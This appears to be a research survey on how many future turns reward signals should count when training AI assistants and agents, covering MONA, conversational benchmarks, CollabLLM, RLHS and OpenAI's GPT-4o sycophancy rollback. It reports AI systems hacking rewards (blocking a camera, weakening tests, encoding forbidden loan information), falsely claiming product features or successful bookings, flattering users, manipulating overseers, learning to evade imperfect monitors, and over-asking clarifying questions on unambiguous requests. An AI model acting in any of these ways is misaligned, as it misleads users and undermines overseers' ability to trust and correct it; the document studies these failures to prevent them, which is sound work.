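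Farquhar and colleagues calculated how an agent would behave if it optimised over horizons from 1 step to all 50. They based the approval on the expected reward of a policy that pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera doesn't bring that policy closer to its goal, so it received no extra approval. The agent behaved as intended with a one-step horizon, but as the horizon grew, it blocked the camera in a larger share of starting positions.

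The team then added random noise to the approval. The agent now had to look further ahead to complete the task, but it could still complete it without hacking. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as an example of a range of horizons that worked, and told Filan that the noise had done less damage than he expected. But people make systematic mistakes, and an overseer who regularly overrated the steps that set up a hack would be a bigger problem than random noise.

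The team also trained neural networks on the game with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from the team's published data and adds an experiment with a less reliable overseer.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

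Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA avoided the hack only because the agent never came across it. They started from an agent that always hacked, and training it with MONA led it to do the task as intended. Removing the credit for later rewards therefore discouraged the hack even in an agent that had already learned it.

The exact approval came from a policy that already played the game perfectly, and a developer who had such a policy could just copy it. Heath replaced the exact approval with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking. The best agent hacked 0% of the time but did the task just 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run once. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little chance to hack, so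 the 0% is weak evidence of safety. The low task rate may also reflect the short training more than a lasting drawback of learned approval.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Hacking returned when the team used observed results to set the approval. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the team used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Because the copy didn't learn, the two models could not develop a code together. But the model in training learned which wording swayed the copy, and the forbidden information affected the decisions again.

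Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve of actions that would help them do it. A less restrictive method is to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. The team expects this to be the right choice in many cases. Asking a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more strategies, but the forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack. Playing out the rest of the task in a simulator is riskier still, especially if the agent itself takes the remaining steps. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates the approval from that, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

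By this ranking, setting γ to 0 between turns is not enough to make training safe. For example, a misleading sales message could score highly on the logged outcomes in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, while a rater who compared it with an honest message before the customer replied might prefer the honest one. Some researchers nevertheless recommend showing raters what happens later, to reduce flattery.

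### What the method gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop single-step hacks, and their main example is flattery. If raters prefer answers that agree with them over true ones, one-step training rewards agreement. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge single steps, arguing that one step is usually easier to check than a long sequence.

MONA may also make a model less capable, because the model can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. The MONA paper's example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. But in a task with an imperfect reward, a surprising strategy with a high score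 may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the move was a good example, since commentators seemed to understand it fairly well once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval of its moves, to see how far it could surpass that amateur. The experiment would measure the loss of capability. Lindner liked the proposal. He expected that MONA could produce systems well beyond human ability, because people can often recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves, as he does with students' research proposals.

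In January 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable, since ordinary reinforcement learning against an imperfect monitor can teach a model to evade it. The advice depended on how capable and closely supervised the systems were, so it may not apply to later agents.

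### The dispute between Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued against this approach in 2020 on the grounds that giving approval good enough to train a capable agent requires forecasting consequences, which makes approval harder to provide than a reward and possibly no safer.

When an agent sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and training then gives the email some of the credit. A supervisor using approval has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. For a long task, that can require knowing in advance which strategies will work. AlphaGo's programmers only had to specify what counts as winning, but a supervisor who approved its moves one by one would have had to understand them.

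Ngo also pointed out that any approval function M corresponds to a reward for far-sighted training. If an agent moves from state s to state s′ by taking action a, the reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in s′)

An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards has M as its optimal Q-value, so it prefers the same actions as a short-sighted agent that maximises M. In the Georgia example at γ = 1, the approval for asking is 1.40 and the next turn is worth 1.0, so the reward is 0.4. The reward for answering at once is 1.32 − 1.0 = 0.32 after a right guess and 1.32 − 0.3 = 1.02 after a wrong one, which averages 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are the example's original immediate rewards. The two kinds of training therefore have the same optimal behaviour if the approval is exact.

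The forecasts could also expose the overseer to manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they can do so in detail, the imagined propaganda may persuade them to approve the first paragraph. But an overseer who can't imagine plans in such detail also can't approve good ones that depend on it, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before its assembly.

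Shah accepted that perfect approval has an equivalent reward, and that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But he thought people are better at judging actions than at specifying rewards, so their mistakes in judging actions would do less harm. The equivalence holds for exact functions, so it doesn't settle which kind of mistake is worse. He added that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback. For difficult tasks, he hoped to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by having other AI systems help a person evaluate it. He conceded that if the agent were more intelligent than the overseer, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences.

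Shah and Ngo both saw their main disagreement as whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah believed that people often judge actions by habits and rules of thumb. Ngo expected that any approval useful for training a highly capable agent would amount to calculating a reward in one's head.

Shah had also suggested that overseers could watch a whole sequence of actions before approving each one. Ngo replied that this would again give the model a reason to manipulate them, since every step leading to a successful manipulation would then earn approval. The loan experiment with the frozen copy supports Ngo's argument. MONA, whose senior author is Shah, excludes observed outcomes from the approval.

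When Filan raised the story of the novel in 2025, Lindner agreed that such a manipulative plan could score best even under MONA. He argued that training was unlikely to find it, because training improves a model in small steps and the early steps towards the plan would bring no extra reward. Filan thought that overseers with partial foresight were dangerous, because they could foresee that a hack would lead to a high reward but not the bad way in which it would do so. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve of preparing the hack, and neither will one who understands exactly how the hack works. Lindner considered partial foresight of this kind unlikely in a person but possible in a prediction market. The frozen copy in the loan task was roughly this kind of overseer, since it showed that a summary would lead to a high reward but not why. Whether MONA is safe with a highly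 capable agent therefore depends less on the training algorithm than on whether overseers can avoid such partial foresight.

### Chat assistants and agents

Standard RLHF already has much of this property. Lindner called it "kind of MONA already" because developers typically train a model to improve a single response. Raters compare answers before the user has replied, so their judgement can't depend on the reply. If they consider later turns, their expectations affect the rating in the way approval does in MONA. This training doesn't reward an assistant for making the user easier to please in the next turn.

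But a single answer can contain more than one step. Models that reason in text may write thousands of tokens before they reply, and training usually credits all of them with the final score. Lindner suggested that strange or coded reasoning could be a kind of multi-step hack within one answer, if it helps the model get a high reward. Treating each turn as one step does not prevent this.

Agent training preserves less of the property, because early steps get credit for later results. Newer methods, such as those in *CAPO* (2026) and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), are designed to assign this credit more precisely to individual actions.

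Giving more credit to decisive steps helps an agent learn useful steps, but it can also help it learn hacks. Suppose a coding agent weakens a test at step 3 and passes it at step 20. Plain GRPO would give all 20 steps the same credit. A method that correctly identified step 3 as decisive would give it more, and the agent would learn to weaken tests faster. Under MONA, the credit for the edit would depend on a reviewer who judged it without knowing that the test would later pass.

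Adding a reward for each step is not enough to restore the protection. In the test-writing experiment, both methods had a reward for each step, and the hacking appeared when training also credited the first step with the second step's reward. Developers would have to stop adding up the rewards, or add them up over only a few steps, and somebody would have to judge the agent's work much more often. To limit how often, Lindner recommended making each step as long as possible without letting the agent do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For a research task, that might mean judging the agent's approach after an hour of work, rather than judging the result after a day as in ordinary training.

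Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see next a test in a realistic setting, where developers try to build the best possible agent for a task and then compare ways of giving approval. His team had started with more complex tasks but simplified them, partly because the language models of the time rarely tried sensible strategies that training could reinforce. By 2025 he expected such a test to be much easier.

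## Does counting later turns improve conversations, and how many turns help?

Assistants do worse when a user reveals a task over several messages than when the same information arrives all at once. Researchers have found this in nearly every model they have tested, and some of them blame one-step training. That cause is harder to show than the failure itself, and so is the claim that counting later turns is the best fix.

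### Lost in conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 test instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each one into single facts. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add the hourly rate, the target of 60 and finally the melting. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours instead of the correct five.

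GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one fact per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, every model did worse on every task than it did with a single message, and the average drop was 39%. When a control version listed the separate facts in one message, the models kept 95% of their performance, so splitting up the facts had lost little information. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model could make several attempts in a conversation but only one in the single-message versions.

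Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times. The score at the 90th percentile fell by 16% on average, while the gap between each model's 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The effect appeared with as few as two messages. In a smaller test of two models, a gap of at least 30 points remained even at the lowest randomness setting.

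The models failed largely because they guessed missing details, proposed a full solution too soon, and then relied on it too heavily when new facts arrived. The two reasoning models tested did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Newer models still do worse when information is spread over several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when the facts arrived gradually, and the best models on single messages weren't necessarily the ones whose performance dropped least. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models that look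 up documents before answering also became less accurate, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

Other tests are closer to real use but less well controlled. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. Some of that fall could be because follow-up questions are harder. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), the requirements for a program grew over eight turns, and in 40% to 73% of tasks the models broke something that had worked before.

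### Why the drop alone doesn't show the cause

None of these tests compares models that differ only in their training, so none can show that one-step training causes the problem. It is a plausible cause, because a reward for the present answer can favour guessing over asking, as in the Georgia example. But a model could also learn to guess by imitating complete answers, or it could be bad at combining facts scattered over a long text.

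Spreading the facts across messages seems to be part of the problem. When the simulated user repeated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway to the 93.0 it scored when given the full instruction at the start. The model's earlier guesses were still in the conversation and may explain much of the remaining loss.

A model can also lose the habit without any reward for later turns. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models in two stages. The models first imitated conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for missing details, until it has all the facts. In the second stage, each model held a conversation, and the researchers trained only its final answer, moving it towards the one the original model gave when it received all the facts together.

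On school mathematics, this closed 75% to 100% of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B solved 71.5% of the problems when it received the facts as one list, but only 44.7% when they came one at a time. The first stage raised the lower figure to 55.6%. The second stage raised it to 60.0% with prewritten replies in the earlier turns, and to 71.7% when the model wrote those replies itself. So about 12 points of the 27-point gain came from practice on the model's own conversations. Such practice is the remedy for covariate shift and doesn't require credit for later turns.

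This doesn't rule out one-step training as a cause of early guessing. Chen and colleagues themselves think that rewards for the next turn reinforce it, and a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Every early message in their data also lacked something necessary, so the researchers knew that waiting was right and could build it into the examples. In ordinary chat, whether to wait or answer depends on the user. A method that learns from later turns could in principle learn when waiting helps.

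### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, built such a method. They define the "multiturn-aware reward" of an answer m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, as

MR(m | h, g) = expected value of R\*(h, m and the later turns | g)

Here R\* scores a whole conversation by adding a task score, such as whether the final program works, to a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, then subtracting a penalty for length. Its expected value is estimated by having the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to w turns. The reward is therefore like a Q-value at γ = 1 that stops after w turns, so w = 0 leaves out everything after the answer.

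In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One answer is code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other is a question about how the user wants the text split. A judge rating single answers for helpfulness prefers the code. A score based only on the task gives both answers zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With two or three turns of look-ahead, the question scores much higher, because the user's reply leads to a correct program.

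Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. In the first, the assistant helped write a document, and the score measured how closely the document's wording matched an existing article. The other two were programming and difficult mathematics problems. The table shows the results for one of four training methods, online DPO, which trains the model on pairs of its own answers ranked by the reward.

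| | Original model | Original model told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: match with the article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: problems solved (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Programs: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

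The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8, 2 and 4 points, and the trained model still failed most of the programming and mathematics tasks. The gain in interactivity was much larger, at 46.3%, but it is weaker evidence. One language model rated interactivity as part of the reward, and another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated it in the test. A model trained to score well with one such judge will probably score well with another, whether or not users benefit.

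The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a different task, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions about short texts. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also failed to answer 28% of the unambiguous ones directly, up from 10%.

The study with 201 people relied on real users and their ratings instead of a simulated user or a language-model judge. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. About 57% of those using CollabLLM rated their document very good, against 39% with the original model. Some participants praised questions that had made them think of new points, while one complained that the assistant asked for information they had already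 given.

People preferred the trained model, but the study doesn't show that the longer horizon was the reason. Neither of the other assistants had received any extra training. An assistant trained on the same conversations with a good one-step reward might have pleased people just as much.

Another experiment on the document task comes closer to isolating the effect of looking ahead. Wu and colleagues compared rewards that looked one, two and three turns ahead against three immediate rewards. One of the immediate rewards had the same components as the multiturn-aware reward, but with the look-ahead window w set to 0. Looking ahead generally produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity. The team considered two turns a good compromise between these gains and the amount of simulation required.

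This is the paper's best evidence that the horizon matters. However, the immediate rewards did not include a forecast of what a question would lead to. At w = 0, a question earned no task reward, although a rater who thought ahead might have scored it highly. The experiment therefore shows that looking ahead works better than ignoring the future, but not that it works better than a one-step reward that includes a forecast. The versions that looked further ahead also needed more computation, and training and testing used the same kind of simulated user.

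### Why two turns may work better than three

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* also compared one, two and three turns of look-ahead, in emotional support conversations, using a method called NeMo. NeMo rewards an answer for how much the simulated user's emotional state and thinking have improved a set number of turns later. Two turns worked best. The researchers explain that looking one turn ahead misses delayed effects, while looking three turns ahead adds too much noise from later answers.

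As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a good answer improves the user's state by 0.3 after one turn, 0.5 after two and 0.55 after three, and each turn adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total noise then has a standard deviation of 0.5 after one turn, 0.71 after two and 0.87 after three. Dividing the effect by the noise gives 0.60, 0.71 and 0.64, so the signal is clearest with two turns. Detecting the effect with three turns would take about 24% more samples than with two.

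With unlimited samples, the noise would average out and three turns would be better, because they capture more of an answer's effect. The best number of turns to count therefore depends on how much data a developer can collect and how long an answer's effects last. The result for NeMo comes from training runs of 80 steps with groups of four answers, so it isn't a general rule about conversations.

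The second turn also contributed only part of NeMo's gain. The original model scored 58.9 for the user's improvement. A version of NeMo that counted only the change from one turn to the next scored 75.4, and the full method scored 79.1. The shorter version therefore kept about four-fifths of the gain, but it still measured how the user reacted to each answer, which one-step training on ratings doesn't do.

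Some effects take far longer than three turns to appear. A tutoring assistant may aim to help students remember material a month later, and a company may want to know whether customers renew a subscription. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is impractical for such goals because there are too many possible states, too few long-term results, and no easy way to tell which answers caused those results.

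Their alternative first uses frequent feedback, such as ratings of single answers, to train a small family of reasonable policies. It then uses the rarer long-term feedback to choose which policy to use for each kind of user. For an assistant, the family might include a brief version, a more detailed one and one that often asks questions. One-step training can produce each version, and only the choice between them depends on long-term feedback.

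A statistical bound explains the saving. With n long-term observations, the error in estimating how good a policy is grows at most in proportion to

√[(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

P describes which policies seem promising before any long-term data come in, Q describes the policy that is best in the long term, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The closer P is to Q, the fewer observations the method needs. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, short-term data had already determined 49, which reduced the need for long-term data by about 98%. This reduction depends on short-term feedback being mostly right about which policies do well in the long term. If none of the policies in the family is good in the long term, choosing well among them won't help much.

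### Deciding which turn deserves the credit

Even when training counts the right number of later turns, it still needs a way to identify which answer caused a good or bad result. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the user's next message as evidence. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), trains customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and use tools, for example to change a flight booking.

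Each time the simulated user replies, it also produces a hidden label for its reaction. Confirming a proposal or supplying information the agent asked for counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing the goal counts as −1, and a vague reply counts as 0. FACA compares these values across several conversations about the same task, at the same point in each. It then adds the resulting advantage, multiplied by 0.5, to the advantage for the final result:

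advantage of an exchange = advantage of the final result + 0.5 × advantage of the user's reaction

Suppose four of eight conversations succeed, and four of the eight users react well to the second exchange. In a failed conversation, every exchange normally gets an advantage of −1. With FACA, the second exchange gets −0.5 if the user reacted well and −1.5 if not. A useful question in a conversation that later failed is therefore penalized less than the mistake that made it fail.

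The two versions differed only in how they assigned credit. They used the same starting model, simulated user, training data and optimisation, and both rewarded the final result. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| | Final result only | Final result and user reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, all nine test sets | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| The same, without the two Telecom sets | 35.9 | 38.6 |
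| 14 billion parameters, all nine test sets | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| The same, without the two Telecom sets | 43.7 | 44.0 |

Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from Telecom, where the user has to carry out some of the steps on a device, so the next message may quickly show whether an instruction worked. In a single run with the smaller model, the gain disappeared when Zhao and colleagues randomised the reactions or shifted them by one exchange. The method therefore used the content and timing of the reactions, but their value depends heavily on the task.

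Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, infer the credit from the final result alone. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model whose scores for the turns add up to a prediction of the result. The score of a turn is the sum, over its tokens, of

β log [probability under the second model / probability under a fixed reference model]

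A turn gets a high score if it resembles turns from successful conversations. The best version divides the actual reward among the turns according to these scores. For instance, if three turns score 2, 1 and 0, they receive about 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward (at a temperature of 1).

The main tests used a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as the assistant and a larger Qwen model as the user. The results below are for training with RLOO.

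| | Before training | Whole reward to every turn | Reward divided by ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring: problems solved (%) | 25.8 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Writing: match with the target document | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Medical advice: diagnosis score | 25.5 | 65.1 | 69.2 |

Dividing the reward at random gave 30.0, 37.8 and 63.2, so most of the benefit came from identifying the right turns. Human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the method matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected from random choices.

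FACA and ITPO improve training on whole conversations, but they don't test how many later turns training should count, because their baselines already count the final result. They do suggest that a poor result from whole-conversation training can come from crude credit assignment rather than too long a horizon.

Developers already have many real follow-up messages, which could replace the hidden labels. Zhao and colleagues describe two earlier training methods that use follow-ups or reactions to judge single answers rather than whole conversations. FLR scores an answer by how likely certain positive or negative follow-ups would be after it. RLUF learns from the reactions of people using a deployed product, and its developers found reward hacking when they optimised for those reactions too strongly.

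Real messages are harder to interpret than labels from a simulator. A user who writes "thanks" may not have noticed an error yet, and one who challenges an answer may be wrong. Many dissatisfied users also leave without writing anything, so a method that learns only from messages would miss them.

### Better recovery, not better single steps

Training on later turns does not improve every answer, so it may not help in short conversations as it does in long ones. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* compared a Qwen model before and after such training in the same situations. After training, the model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in the grid game Frozen Lake.

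The results were different when the researchers inserted a wrong step. The trained model then made the better next move in about two-thirds of cases. It went on to complete 51.3% of the Frozen Lake games, compared with 38.6% for the original model, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%.

The researchers measured the quality of a step differently in the two tasks. In Frozen Lake they calculated its exact Q-value, which includes expected future reward, so the trained model's steps were no better even with later effects included. In programming they counted the tests the current program passed. This count omits the value of a failed attempt that reveals something useful, so it may underrate the trained model.

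These agents worked with programs and games rather than talking to people. If the same pattern holds in conversation, the benefit will depend on how long users stay. A user who asks only one question gains nothing from an assistant that recovers well in the fourth turn, and may get a slightly worse first answer. REFUEL similarly did worse than ordinary one-step training on the first turn.

Varying the permitted number of steps during training reduced the problem. Exact feedback on each step also helped in Frozen Lake. Exact values weren't available for tool use, and two methods that used estimated feedback didn't help there. An assistant's developer is also more likely to have only estimates.

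### What simulated users leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users, who are more patient and cooperative than real ones. Laban and Hayashi think their results probably underestimate the losses in real use because the user in their tests always supplied enough information in the end, though they also say their conversations aren't representative of those people have with assistants. The user in *Found in Conversation* never changed goals. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users revised or redirected their requests partway through, and performance dropped substantially across model families.

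Training with a cooperative user can make clarifying questions look too valuable. In the Georgia example, asking scores 1.40 and answering at once scores 1.32, but this assumes that every user replies to the question. If 10% leave instead and the next turn then scores zero, asking is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.30. Answering at once becomes the better choice when more than 8% of users leave after a question, provided that nobody leaves after a direct answer. A simulator that always replies would teach the assistant to ask even when real users would rather have an immediate guess.

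The CollabLLM study had real participants but didn't test whether irritating questions make users leave. Participants received $10 per conversation and had to continue for at least eight turns. They could rate an irritating question badly, but they couldn't abandon the conversation as an ordinary user can.

Training with a simulated user can also reward skills that help only with that simulator. In CollabLLM's document task, the simulated user worked from a summary of an existing article, and the score measured how closely the assistant's document matched that article. The assistant could therefore improve its match by asking the simulator for hidden details. A real user who starts with only a rough idea may not have such details, and may benefit more from a draft to react to.

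The NeMo researchers checked their simulator more thoroughly than most. People rated its outputs for plausibility, and the ranking of assistants stayed much the same when another language model ran the simulator. Four annotators also preferred NeMo's conversations to those of the strongest competing method on most criteria. But much of NeMo's lead over that method depended on the simulator. The lead shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5 when the simulated users' emotional patterns differed from those in training. On real counselling dialogues, NeMo still led, scoring 3.11 out of 5 for overall reply quality, against 2.96.

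### Testing the horizon alone

A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same opening prompts with the same amount of computation, varying only how many later turns count: none, one, two, three or all. Every copy would have to practise on its own conversations, so that covariate shift didn't favour the longer horizons, and the same judge would have to score them all. REFUEL's comparison with a version that rewarded only the last answer came close to this. The longer horizon did slightly better, but the user was simulated.

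The one-step condition should have two versions, one in which raters judge only the current answer and one in which they also estimate how it would affect the rest of the conversation. If the second version did as well as the longer horizons, developers could get the same benefit by asking raters for this estimate. If it did worse, that would suggest that people can't predict the later effects well enough.

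The test would then assign real users to the models at random and let the users leave whenever they liked. It should measure whether users got what they came for, how long it took, and whether the result was still good some days later. Ratings at the end of a conversation wouldn't be enough, because a user may be pleased with advice that turns out to be wrong.

Such a test would need about 4,100 users per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 63%. The CollabLLM study had about 67 per assistant, enough to detect a difference of about 24 percentage points. A company with millions of users could run the larger test within its normal service, but a university group would struggle to recruit that many people.

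## Which reward horizon leads to more deception and manipulation?

Supporters of short and long horizons each argue that theirs makes assistants more honest. If a rater judges an answer before the user has acted on it, a false but pleasing answer can score well. If the reward also depends on what the user does later, the assistant can increase its reward by influencing the user. Experiments have produced both kinds of harm, but few varied only the horizon.

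### Rating advice before acting on it

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice can distort that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm this does and tested a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The paper was published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026.

In their main task, a customer chooses among three items in an online shop, such as three televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot has the list of features, so the customer has to ask, and then buys one item or none. The utility of the outcome is

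- 0 if the customer buys nothing,
- −1 if the item lacks the required feature, and
- the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, if the item has the feature.

If the two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one has a utility of 1 and buying the other has a utility of 0.77.

Suppose that none of the three has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves and the utility is 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one has it, a customer who is 95% sure of the claim expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. The actual utility of buying it is −1. Liang and colleagues call the customer's expectation the foresight value. Their alternative, the hindsight value, is the expected utility according to a simulator that has no access to the conversation. The chatbot's answer still affects which television the customer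 buys, but a false claim can't change the simulated result of buying it.

The chatbots were Llama models with seven and eight billion parameters. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes, and judged which of two conversations was better. It gave immediate feedback right after the customer's decision, and hindsight feedback after the simulated outcome showed whether the item met the requirement. The table gives the results for the smaller chatbot, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

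| Training | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. Hindsight made utility positive even when the small chatbot's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

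Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of the eight-billion-parameter chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked about the items, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
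|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. However, the study is smaller than it looks because it used ten shopping scenarios with replies generated in advance, so participants in the same scenario judged the same chatbot's replies to the same questions. They also weren't spending their own money.

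A chatbot trained with hindsight can also leave out information the customer needs. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Hindsight covered only the item the customer had bought, so it gave them no reason to complain.

A theorem in the paper shows how far ahead hindsight has to reach. If raters learn what happens over the next N steps, their estimate of the difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

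γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20, and 0.13 for N = 40. A customer can check a television's resolution on the day it arrives, but the results of career advice may take years to appear.

The shopping experiment is better evidence against uninformed ratings than against one-step training. A rater with the list of features could have rejected the false claim about 8K resolution without seeing a simulated outcome. Delaying the rating matters more when the facts needed to judge the answer aren't available yet, such as when a user asks whether they will enjoy a new job.

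### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company completed the release on April 25 and began a full rollback on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that it planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

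OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals scored the model's answers in training, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

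The two explanations differ on whether the cause is the reward horizon or the mix of signals. OpenAI's description doesn't indicate that the update changed how many turns the reward covered. If the main signal also scored single answers, one-step training had restrained flattery with one mix of signals and encouraged it with another. But OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the changes, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment.

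OpenAI's tests before release were also too narrow. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Measuring long-term satisfaction might have revealed the problem if users had grown tired of the flattery, but it would have been less useful for users who stayed happy with an assistant that encouraged their anger or confirmed their doubts.

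### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. This older study is often relevant to warnings about long horizons, but its best-known result comes from single-turn conversations.

| Conversation | Turns | What the model learned |
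|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 1 | To encourage harmful habits |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had worked |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To play down the risks so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views |

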